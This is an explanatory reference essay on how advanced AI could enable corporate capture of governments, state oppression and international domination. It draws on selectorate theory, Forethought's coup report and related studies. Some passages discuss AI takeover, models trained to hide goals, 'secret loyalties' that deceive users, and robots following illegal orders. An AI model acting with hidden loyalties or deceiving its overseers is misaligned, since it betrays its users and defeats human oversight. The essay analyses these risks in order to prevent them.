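# Preventing corporate capture, state oppression and international domination through advanced AI

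## The three dangers and the terms used for them

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds top human experts in the fields that confer power, such as cyber operations, weapons research and strategy. Whoever controls such systems could use them to do much of what now requires the cooperation of large numbers of people, which could create three dangers. The first is corporate capture, in which a company gains enough influence over a government to escape its control or direct it. The second is state oppression, in which a government uses its power to strip its own population of rights and of the means to resist. The third is international domination, in which a state or bloc of states gains the ability to impose its will on others that have no effective way to refuse. The three are hard to prevent together because a remedy for one often strengthens the actor behind another, and because no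 company or state wants to accept limits that its rivals don't face.

Writers still rely on invented cases to illustrate the most extreme corporate capture. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the fictional US developer Apex AI automates AI research in 2029 and pulls ahead of its competitors. The government, afraid of losing to China, merges the country's AI projects under an Oversight Council. Apex takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. The president later proposes to block a merger that would put 60% of the computing power for US AI in one company. The council's systems, all built on Apex technology, forecast economic collapse if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. Capture could also happen on a smaller scale. If a ministry ran its benefits payments on one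 developer's models and had no substitute at hand, it would have to take the developer's demands on prices or legislation seriously.

State oppression is easier to imagine. In another invented example, from *AI’s Political Impact*, the sixth chapter of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, a city installs AI cameras to ease traffic and speed up ambulances, and residents welcome them. Then, during a peaceful protest over the cost of living, the authorities use the same cameras to identify and track the marchers. Such equipment is common. The chapter cites a Carnegie Endowment index that found AI surveillance in at least 75 countries as of 2019. The World Bank announced the report on August 4, 2026, in the press release *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*.

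International domination could arise if one state's AI systems learned to find every missile submarine its rivals keep at sea and to break into the networks that carry their launch orders. The rivals would still have their weapons but could no longer deter anyone with them. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes the general case as a lead in military and intelligence AI large enough to neutralise adversaries' deterrents and defences. The usual term is "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead in capability large enough to overcome all rivals combined.

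### Power, capture and oppression

All three dangers concern power. The standard definition comes from the sociologist Max Weber, who described power as the chance that a person, in dealings with others, can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs adapt this to mean an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Their broader definition also covers an actor that gets its way because nobody thinks of resisting or because everybody depends on it, and much of the worry about AI concerns this kind of power.

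The World Bank chapter describes four power relations. Countries gain power over one another by controlling chips, data centres, cloud networks, data and critical minerals. Companies and governments have power over each other, since companies hold the technology and governments have authority over markets, regulation and public purchasing. Companies have power over individuals when a market leaves users and workers few alternatives, and states have power over citizens because they can watch them and shape public debate. International domination is a failure of the relation between countries, corporate capture of the one between companies and governments, and state oppression of the one between states and citizens. A company's power over its users and workers is a separate problem (Uber manages about 9 million drivers by algorithm, according to the chapter), though the money and data it yields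 can also help the company influence governments.

The term "capture" predates AI governance. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit, for example by having the state license a trade to keep newcomers out. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter test, under which regulation must repeatedly favor the industry's interest over the public's, and the industry must have intended this and worked for it. They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the rules still do some good. An AI developer could capture the government itself, not only a regulator. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, compares today's technology companies with the East India Company of the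 early nineteenth century, which had its own army. The essay concedes that the modern companies lack that military and economic weight, and bases the comparison on their cultural and political influence.

A company has captured a government when the government can no longer refuse it and enforce the refusal. Ordinary lobbying falls short of that. According to the World Bank chapter, the number of US firms that lobby on AI-related issues nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025. The count is rough, because it adds up the filing categories for science, computing and manufacturing and counts a firm again for each category it lobbies in. But a government lobbied by a thousand firms can still refuse them all. When Spain passed a law in 2021 that made delivery platforms treat couriers as employees, Deliveroo left the country and Spain kept its law. Bribery need not amount to capture either. In Indonesia,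 investigators found that officials had rigged the tender for a national data centre in return for kickbacks, which cost the state about 140.8 billion rupiah, and the state held those officials to account. The chapter describes two conditions that bring a government closer to capture even without lobbying. A company can credibly threaten to leave when switching to another supplier would be costly, and officials may have to learn what the technology does from the firms they regulate.

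Oppression needs a similar boundary, because every state watches and coerces some of its people. Lawful policing differs from oppression because it is subject to a check, meaning an actor or rule that can block, reverse or punish another actor's use of power. Police usually need a warrant to tap a telephone, and they leave a record that a defence lawyer can challenge. But an AI system can flag a person and trigger an investigation without human review, and the person may have no way to contest a classification based on bad data. Democracies face this risk too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) points to police departments across the United States that have worked with private companies to deploy predictive policing, software that forecasts where crime will occur or who will commit it. Whether such a programme oppresses anyone depends largely on what courts, legislators and journalists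 can do about it. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Israel used counterterrorism phone-tracking technology to trace infections, and faced legal challenges. The evidence is more troubling where checks are weaker. Research cited in the World Bank chapter found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import facial-recognition AI, especially after unrest, and that the technology then suppressed later unrest.

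### Domination without interference

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition of political philosophy, argues that one party can dominate another without ever interfering with it. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, sets out Pettit's three conditions, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, "with impunity and at will", in choices the other could otherwise make. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kindly master never gives an order. Pettit considers the slave unfree because the master could still step in at any moment and would answer to nobody. The slave will probably arrange his life to keep the master content.

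People can also suffer interference without domination, as when a friend locks up a drinker's bottles and the drinker may be thankful. Some philosophers reject the whole approach and hold that only actual or likely interference makes a person less free. On their view, a kindly master's slave has a fair amount of liberty despite having a bad legal status.

Republican writers extend the idea to states, but it is difficult to apply to an ally's protection. In 2025 the United States launched the Pax Silica Initiative, a programme to secure the supply chains behind AI. The signatories listed in the World Bank chapter, among them Japan, India and the United Kingdom, tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade far more than it relies on them for exports. The chapter argues that such dependence can influence a weaker country's choices of technology without a threat or even a hint. The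 stronger country is then in the position of the kindly master. As a precedent, the chapter cites the disputes over genetically modified organisms, in which states close to the European Union tended to be early to ratify the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on the subject, while states close to the United States held back. This evidence is only suggestive, because the chapter allows that some governments may have signed to attract capital and infrastructure, and countries with similar interests tend both to ally and to agree. An ally's protection becomes domination when the protected state could not refuse a demand even if it badly wanted to, because it has no other protector or supplier and no rule or institution can make the protector keep its commitments.

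### Extreme concentration and AI takeover

Capture of one ministry, or oppression in one small country, would be a grave harm without changing the world's order. Stead and Hobbs, who call the recent dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War a "warning shot", reserve the phrase "extreme AI-driven power concentration" for something larger. Their definition has three parts, all of them necessary:

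- **Acquisition.** AI lets a single actor or a small group gain power. The group may have better models, more hardware, or some other asset that AI multiplies, such as a security service.
- **Disempowerment.** The group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, whether politically, economically, by force, or through control of what they know and believe.
- **Entrenchment.** The result sustains itself, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

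A company with a quarter of the world's AI hardware meets part of the first condition and neither of the other two. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts one has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections would fail.

The second condition puts Stead and Hobbs at odds with Pettit. Stead and Hobbs hold that power from AI does harm only when an actor uses it in a way that disempowers others. On Pettit's account, an unaccountable state with an overwhelming AI lead dominates its neighbours as soon as it gains that lead, however generous it is. The disagreement matters in practice because a government that trusts itself to use a lead kindly will find Stead and Hobbs's view more comfortable. The third condition brings the two views somewhat closer,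 since a benevolent power that nobody can remove is safe only while it stays benevolent.

In all of these cases people hold the power, unlike in an AI takeover, where AI systems pursue goals of their own and seize control from everyone, including their makers. Much safety research aims to prevent takeover by solving the alignment problem, which means making AI reliably do what its operators want. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post separate from the 80,000 Hours profile, argues that solving alignment would not remove the danger from people, since a perfectly obedient system would serve whoever gives it orders. But 80,000 Hours notes that some of the same dynamics could let either misaligned AI systems or the people who control AI seize power. A secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group, has features of both problems, because the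 system deceives most of its users, as in a takeover, but does so for the benefit of that person or group.

### Who holds the inputs now

Frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build the most capable models of their time, need specialised chips, data centres to house them, and a supply chain that runs back to refined metals. Akimitsu (2026) measured how concentrated each step is in *Artificial Intelligence*. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks who owns the chips in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and *Hyperscalers control most compute*. TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) gives Synergy Research Group's latest market shares for cloud computing, the rental of computing power over the internet.

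| Input | Largest holders | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | China, about 99% of production | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML (Netherlands), 100% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Packaging of AI chips | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |
| Sales of AI chips | Nvidia (US), 83% by value | First quarter of 2026 | Stead and Hobbs |
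| Ownership of AI computing power | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 71% together | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Cloud services | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Third quarter of 2026 | TelecomTV |
| Releases of frontier models | Chinese organisations 79 of 164, American 68 | 2025 | Akimitsu |

Epoch AI estimates that Google owns roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power and that all Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity they rent abroad. Stead and Hobbs put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at over two-thirds. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which five companies together hold 71% and each of the top US owners holds more than China's 5%.

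OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the computing power they use, so a developer that could dictate terms to a ministry may itself have to accept terms from the company that owns its computers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's supply at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. This may be changing. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) lists Anthropic and SpaceX/xAI among the ten largest cloud providers for the first time, with 2% and 3% of the market.

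How concentrated AI models are depends on whether one counts companies or countries. Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each holder's share of a market, adds the squares and multiplies by 10,000, so that a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Model usage on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many developers' models, scored about 1,150 in July 2026, and no provider had as much as a fifth of it. Grouped by country, frontier-model releases scored about 5,539 in 2026, up from 2,977 in 2023, because nearly all of them come from the United States and China. These measures are limited, since OpenRouter is a single platform, the 2026 country score rests on only 23 models, and neither measure shows who has the most capable system. Even so, they suggest that companies still compete for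 users, which bears on the danger of corporate capture, and that two countries produce most frontier models, which bears on the danger of international domination.

Control is most concentrated further back in the supply chain, often outside both AI developers and the country where they work. Gallium makes up so little of a chip's cost that a price rise barely matters, but chipmakers cannot make the chip without it. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. Dependent allies also have this kind of leverage. Three companies make all of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and two of them, SK Hynix and Samsung, are from South Korea, a signatory of Pax Silica.

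## How advanced AI weakens the limits on power

Rulers and executives depend on other people to carry out their orders. A president who wants to close a newspaper needs police officers to raid its offices, prosecutors to bring a case, and many clerks and engineers to keep the country running. A chief executive who wants to deceive a regulator needs staff to do the work and keep quiet. Any of these people can refuse, leak or quit, and if enough of them do, the plan fails. Advanced AI could do their jobs, but it would not be able to refuse unless somebody deliberately built in that ability.

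This dependence may also explain why elites ever agreed to share power. In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), Moritz von Knebel reviews research on the rise of modern democracy and finds that rulers often had practical reasons to extend the vote. Rulers could raise mass armies more easily if they gave recruits political rights, and most universal suffrage laws in Europe came around major wars. Citizens who paid higher taxes to fund wars wanted a say in return. Industrialists later needed educated workers, who could bargain for more. The review leaves out some other causes, such as a country's earlier experience of political pluralism, so it doesn't show how much of democracy's rise came from this dependence. But if a good part of it did, a state that no longer needs soldiers, taxpayers or skilled workers has less reason to keep sharing power.

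### The price of loyalty

Selectorate theory, a model of how leaders stay in office, makes it possible to quantify how much rulers depend on their supporters. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) describes two groups that every ruler has to deal with. The selectorate is everyone with some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler cannot do without. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate that chose his successor was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but the winning coalition was only the Republican Guard and Hussein's clan.

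A ruler can keep the coalition loyal with private goods that only supporters receive, such as rigged contracts or protection from prosecution, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water or the rule of law. *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of lecture slides from the University of Chicago, uses a simple version of the model to show how this choice depends on the size of the coalition.

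Suppose a ruler has $10 billion a year to spend. A million citizens could become essential supporters, and 10,000 of them currently are. A challenger offers to spend the entire budget on a new coalition of the same size, which comes to $1 million for each member. But nobody knows who will be in the new coalition, and each citizen has a 1 in 100 chance of a place, so the challenger's promise is worth an average of $10,000 to each of them. The ruler can guarantee the existing supporters their places, and so only has to pay each of them $10,000 to match the offer. This costs $100 million a year, and the ruler keeps the other $9.9 billion.

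Now suppose AI takes over the work of all but 50 of the supporters. A challenger could promise $200 million to each member of a coalition of 50, but the chance of a place falls to 1 in 20,000, so the promise is still worth $10,000. The ruler pays 50 people $10,000 each, or $500,000 in all. Excluding the cost of running the AI, loyalty now costs 1/200 of what it did before. In general, the cost of loyalty is (W/S) × R, where W is the size of the winning coalition, S the size of the selectorate and R the budget.

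When a ruler needs fewer supporters, the public loses more than the supporters do. Suppose a clean-water programme costs $5 million and is worth $1,000 to each of a country's million citizens. A challenger would promise to build it, so a ruler who refused would have to compensate each supporter with another $1,000. With 10,000 supporters, this would cost $10 million, so the ruler saves money by building the programme, and the other citizens get clean water only because they share a supply with the supporters. With 50 supporters, compensation would cost only $50,000, so the ruler doesn't build the programme, even though it would be worth $1 billion to the population.

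| | 10,000 necessary supporters | 50 necessary supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Private payment to each supporter | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Total cost of loyalty | $100 million | $500,000 |
| Most the ruler would spend on a public good worth $1,000 to each citizen | $10 million | $50,000 |

The example assumes that a million people could still join the coalition. AI might shrink that pool as well, if only a few thousand officers and engineers know how to run the systems. With a selectorate of 5,000 and a coalition of 50, a supporter's chance of a place under the challenger goes back up to 1 in 100. The ruler must again pay $100 million, or $2 million each. The higher payments don't help anyone outside the coalition, because in the model a ruler's willingness to pay for public goods depends only on the coalition's size.

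Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that leaders who care only about staying in office would choose a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate. Until now, leaders could not make the coalition as small as they liked, because an army of 50 cannot hold a country. There is some support for the claim that coalition size matters. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2023) found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they hold office, but that the size of the winning coalition has a larger effect than time in office. However, two of the three helped create the theory, and the political scientist Jessica Weeks disputes one of its main assumptions. She points out that senior figures in autocracies often have their own power, based on seniority or competence, and need not lose it when the ruler falls, which would make them readier to defect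 than the model implies. The drop from 10,000 supporters to 50 is also far outside the range of cases on which anyone has tested the theory.

### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research nonprofit Forethought, considers what would happen if a coup needed almost no human supporters. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group illegitimately seizes a state by relying on AI instead of human supporters. The report assumes systems well beyond those of 2025, including AI that surpasses top human experts in strategy and cyber offence, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from stepping in. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect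 other soldiers to be loyal too. The report identifies three risk factors that could make this protection fail.

A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to that one leader. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a military threatened by a rival rushes to buy AI-controlled robots. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the commander-in-chief but doesn't make clear which takes priority when the two conflict, and in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. A careful military would want to settle this question first, but that is hard because leaders have legitimate authority, commanders may be reluctant to field a weapon that decides for itself whether an order is lawful, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the president may disagree about what the law requires.

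**Secret loyalties.** Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely to benefit from AI systems that are secretly loyal to someone, because they control the systems from which many others are built. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it. In 2025, such deception was crude and easy to discover, and it took so much technical work that a company's staff would probably have noticed. If AI systems did most of a company's research, fewer employees would be able to notice. A loyalty built into one generation of systems could then pass into the next, and eventually into systems that a government or an army buys. Detection methods will also improve, so the danger depends partly on whether outside auditors have tools and access as good as the developer's.

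A few people might gain exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. Rising costs could reduce the number of frontier developers, and security rules within each one could restrict the best models to senior executives or officials. Even sensible precautions can concentrate access. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws largely on its own. It gave selected companies, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, early access so that they could repair their systems. The restriction gave defenders a head start, but it also let one private company decide who could use the capability and who could prepare for it.

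Each factor makes the others worse. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best research systems could more easily build a secret loyalty into an AI system, which could then perform badly for everyone except the person it secretly served. Someone who seized power this way could then replace even the allies who had helped, which in the terms of selectorate theory would shrink the coalition of 50 to one.

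The report shows how such a coup could work, but not that one is likely. Its scenarios are invented, and most of its military routes require armed forces to deploy fully autonomous weapons widely. The fourth route, in which a small group secretly builds a robot army, doesn't require this but needs far greater advances in manufacturing. Forethought believes that safeguards such as independent audits and shared access could make the risk very low.

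### How a company could capture a government

Corporate capture could begin with purchases that make sense at the time. A defence ministry buys from the developer with the best system, because the country might lose a war with the second-best one. It then lets some of its specialists go because the AI does their work better. A few years later, nobody in the ministry can check the product. Forethought warns that a developer with a large lead could become both the main supplier of AI for military systems and the only organisation with the expertise to vet it. If that company objects to a proposed regulation, the ministry has to rely on the company's own assessment of how the regulation would affect national defence.

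An AI company's money would also give it influence over the government. As AI replaces workers, more of a country's income goes to the companies that own the AI, and a government that depends on their taxes cannot risk losing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a cycle in which companies use economic power to influence policy, and favourable policy makes them richer. It cites the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both governments and public attitudes. Tobacco companies needed farmers and factory workers, however, and governments could raise cigarette taxes without weakening the army. A government would find it harder to refuse an AI developer that supplied its army and funded much of its budget.

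A company that has automated its research and management might need very few employees, which leaves fewer people who can slow it down or tell the press when they object to what it is doing. In the most extreme of Forethought's scenarios, a company with its own automated factories responds to an attempt to break it up by building a drone army. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a less violent version, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy so radically that democratic institutions break. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome with very large consequences. A government has ways to stop the process early on, because it still commands the police and can hire its own experts or buy from a competitor. It loses those options gradually, as contracts come up for renewal and specialists retire.

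### Surveillance and protest

Most governments have legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. A police force cannot investigate every unpaid fine or incorrect tax return, so it leaves most people alone. With cheap AI labour, it could investigate all of them, or only those of the government's opponents. After cameras identified the people at a march, an AI system could search their records for offences and issue penalties. Each penalty might be lawful on its own, but the marchers would still learn that protesting gets them punished, and the state would not need officers willing to beat them.

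China provides the best-known evidence on the first part of this pathway. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI and autocracy strengthen each other by comparing local unrest with local purchases of facial-recognition AI. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*, they identified 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 in GDELT, a database of events drawn from news reports. They also examined nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that unrest in an area led its government to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

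The study also looked at the companies that supplied the technology. According to MIT News, it found that government spending on political control stimulates further innovation in AI, which in turn entrenches the regime. In facial recognition, at least, the Chinese state's demand for control seems to have helped the country's industry rather than held it back.

A database built from news reports misses protests that no outlet covered, so part of a fall in recorded unrest could be a fall in reporting. The cameras also supported a large human police force, so the study is good evidence that AI makes existing repression more effective, but much weaker evidence that a state could do without police officers.

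*From Democracies to Autocracies* defines authoritarianism by practices instead of by type of regime, so a democracy can have authoritarian practices in its policing or welfare system while still holding elections. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study in which only a fifth of democracies averted breakdown once they had begun to decline. These figures do not isolate the effect of AI, and many of the declines began before AI was widespread, but they suggest that new tools of control will often reach governments whose checks on power are already weakening.

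### A widening national lead

A country could come to dominate others through an intelligence explosion, very rapid AI progress that occurs when AI systems take over the work of improving AI. The first country where this happened might make years of research progress in months. Its companies would outcompete foreign ones, its government would have more to spend on weapons, and AI would design those weapons faster than rivals could copy them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that in the extreme case, a single country, company or person could end up with almost all global power. Whether any country could get so far ahead is disputed.

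Human refusal limits what states do abroad as well as at home. Research cited by von Knebel finds that democracies are more selective about the wars they enter, in part because voters punish leaders for failed ones. A government with robot soldiers would have fewer deaths to answer for and less need to persuade young people that a war was worth fighting. A lead in AI would therefore remove some of the domestic opposition to using it against other countries.

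*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that in an arms race, commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and may be cheaper. As AI systems take over, operations become too complex for people to supervise meaningfully. The paper suggests that each country might benefit from insisting that its enemies keep humans in charge of their weapons, because even a hostile officer can balk at an order to destroy a city.

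The domestic and international dangers are also connected. Forethought points out that if one country gained a large lead in AI and a small group then seized power there, the group could in effect control the rest of the world. Foreign governments therefore have a strong interest in the leading country's constitutional safeguards, even though they have no vote there.

### Losing influence without a seizure

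A population could lose control of its institutions even if no president, general or executive tried to take it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people keep institutions in line explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because economies and states cannot function without people. The implicit influence is easier to overlook. A consumer can buy coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply it, and they do so because the consumer has money, which usually comes from a job. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and payments for labour have stayed close to 60% for over a century.

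If AI did most of the work, much less money would reach households, and companies would have less reason to produce what households want. The state would likewise have less reason to serve its citizens. It would raise its revenue from AI companies, keep order with machines, and use AI to draft and interpret laws that few people could understand. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a company that insisted on human oversight would lose business to one that did not, and a ministry that kept its human analysts would fall behind its foreign counterparts.

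The outcome might look pleasant for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over what happens. Crime might fall and public services might improve. Citizens would still vote, but politicians would rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because they could not compete with AI systems for land and energy.

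States that live on oil revenue offer a partial test, since they too depend little on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a tax on AI use, argues that such states lose the incentive to look after their people, and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. The claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. The Gulf states better support a narrower claim, which von Knebel also makes, that countries can grow rich on natural resources and remain authoritarian. Their citizens receive money from the state and have little say in how it governs. But these states still need citizens to staff their offices and security forces, and a fully automated state would not.

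Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to correct another can shift the burden from one to the other. If AI took people's jobs, for instance, voters could make the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would turn an economic problem into a political one, because citizens would depend on the state for their living while the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Similarly, they argue, a government with the power to protect people from manipulative AI could also decide what they may read.

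Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest if automation is nearly complete. The labour share of US income stayed stable through a century of earlier automation, and if people keep some work that AI cannot do well, they keep some of their leverage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks for an account of why correction would fail, and Kulveit and colleagues do offer one. They argue that the same incentives to replace people act on companies, governments and culture at once, so each would be losing human influence just when the others needed its help. This makes correction harder but not impossible. A government that still answers to voters could decide early on to reserve certain jobs, such as those of judges and soldiers, for people.

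### What citizens, courts and journalists gain

AI could also strengthen the people who hold rulers to account. In an afternoon, a reporter could search a million pages of procurement records for signs of fraud, and a defendant who cannot afford a lawyer could get competent advice. Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, is hopeful about such uses. In a podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, recorded in December 2025, she favoured using AI tools to help people make sense of the world and giving several branches of government access to the best systems.

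Some writers expect AI to weaken autocrats. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), an essay on AI and the law, argues that authoritarian states will become less secure in the long run, because AI crosses borders easily and exposes them to attack by hackers and other AI systems. *On Selectorate Theory and the Narrowing Window*, a forum post, accepts that AI will reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs to stay in power, but observes that AI needs centralised infrastructure, which is easy to attack. Both points are plausible, but a ruler who fears sabotage has no particular reason to treat citizens better and may well watch them more closely.

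Forethought accepts part of the objection. If everyone had access to the most powerful capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could use the same capabilities to stop it. Citizens with good AI would also be better at detecting abuses and organising against them. But exposing an abuse does not stop it unless other people act. A journalist who exposes a crime needs prosecutors to pursue it, and a judge who orders a prisoner's release needs guards to carry out the order. If the guards are machines that obey the president, the president can keep the prisoner locked up even if AI-assisted legal research helped win the case.

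The idea that privately held AI could help citizens keep governments in check resembles an older argument for private gun ownership. Von Knebel finds little correlation between an armed citizenry and democracy. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, yet they needed NATO air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi in 2011. Defenders of the theory reply that armed citizens don't need to be able to win, as long as they make repression harder. AI in private hands might deter a government in the same way, but robots would also make repression easier.

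The strength of the objection therefore depends on timing. Journalists and courts can already use AI, while governments still need human police and soldiers, so for now citizens could gain as much from AI as their rulers do. Citizens will be in a worse position once the state can replace the people who might refuse its orders. Forethought concludes that rules on whom government AI obeys must be in place before AI can meaningfully assist a coup, because a leader who already commands a loyal AI workforce would have little reason to accept them.

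## Why a remedy for one danger can worsen another

A government could nationalise an AI company it feared. The owners would lose their influence over ministers, but a president who already commands the police and the army would also control the country's best AI. If the government left the company alone, its executives could refuse to help a president abuse power, but they could also refuse lawful orders.

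Preventing all three dangers together requires an arrangement in which every powerful actor faces a check, including the actors who do the checking. Companies and states also have to accept that arrangement, which is difficult when each fears being the only one to give something up. A treaty might meet the first requirement but attract no signatures, or every country might sign one that leaves its inspectors answerable to nobody.

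### Five remedies and three dangers

The table below is this reference's own synthesis. It assumes that each remedy works as its supporters intend and that nothing else changes. Under state ownership, the government owns and runs the frontier developers. Corporate independence leaves them privately owned, with a legal right to refuse the government. Under open release, developers publish the trained parameters (weights) of their models, so anyone with the hardware can run them. A national lead keeps one country ahead of every rival. A world body is an international institution that inspects or runs frontier development everywhere.

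| Remedy | Corporate capture | State oppression | International domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Reduces it, because no private owner remains to bargain with ministers | Worsens it, because the officials who command the police also command the AI, and no company can refuse them | Worsens it, because the state can turn the whole industry to military use |
| Corporate independence | Worsens it, because the government cannot compel a supplier it needs | Reduces it, as long as developers choose to refuse abusive orders | Uncertain, because companies can sell to weaker countries and can also cut them off |
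| Open release | Reduces it, because customers can run a model without its developer's consent | Uncertain, because dissidents and the secret police get the same tools | Reduces it slightly, because weaker countries get the models but lack the hardware to run as many copies |
| National lead | Worsens it, because a government afraid of losing the lead hesitates to discipline the company that provides it | Worsens it, because a race gives officials a reason for secrecy and emergency powers | Moves it, because rivals can no longer dominate the leader but the leader can dominate them |
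| World body | Reduces it, because a company cannot escape the rules by moving abroad | Uncertain, because inspectors could expose a repressive government or protect one that has influence over them | Reduces it if the members control the body, and worsens it if the body controls the members |

No remedy reduces all three dangers, although extra safeguards can soften the worst effects of each remedy. Some entries are also more certain than others. State ownership removes a company's ability to refuse the state almost by definition, but the effect of open release depends on how much hardware matters. If a small country and Google download the same model, Google can run far more copies of it, and that advantage could be decisive or trivial depending on the task.

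The table also leaves out dangers that don't come from concentrated power, such as the risk that open release could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours accepts that a single AI developer would face less pressure to cut corners on safety, and that fewer actors with dangerous capabilities would mean less catastrophic misuse. But it adds that trying to become the only developer could raise the stakes of competition and make powerful actors more willing to gamble. It proposes sharing the best capabilities widely when this is safe, and otherwise giving them to several trusted parties, such as Congress and outside auditors.

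Even a narrow safeguard can remove a check by accident. In her interview with Qureshi, Hadshar gives the example of audits that search AI systems for secret loyalties. A well-meaning company might hide a mechanism in its military AI that would let it disable the system if a president tried to seize power. Removing the mechanism after a thorough audit would protect the government from the company but leave the public less protected from the government. This is a weak argument against audits, since outsiders couldn't tell whether a company had hidden a mechanism for good or treacherous reasons. The company and the government could instead agree openly on who may shut the system down and under what conditions, although somebody would have to enforce the agreement.

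In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that neither governments nor companies can safely be "fully entrusted" with highly capable AI, and he wants checks on both. He has an interest in this position because it would let his company keep its independence, but he also wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models, which would constrain Anthropic.

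Amodei's view of international power is less symmetrical. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. He suggests that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He uses the comparison to explain why democracies should lead, but it explains equally well why countries outside the coalition would fear it, whatever its intentions.

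### Restraint at home and abroad

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that security requires restraining both rulers at home and states abroad. Under anarchy, armed rivals can attack one another because no authority stands above them. A population can escape anarchy by giving a ruler enough force to keep the peace, but under this hierarchy the ruler can attack the population. If the population breaks up the ruler's forces to protect itself, it may become vulnerable to neighbouring states.

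Deudney uses the term "negarchy" for an arrangement that provides both, in which the parties restrain one another without submitting to a master. His main historical example is the American union between its founding and the Civil War. The states gave up separate foreign policies and the right to fight one another, but kept their own militias. The federal government had only a small standing army, and the president, Congress and the courts divided its authority. The example is only partly encouraging, since the union protected slavery for decades and ended in a war between its members.

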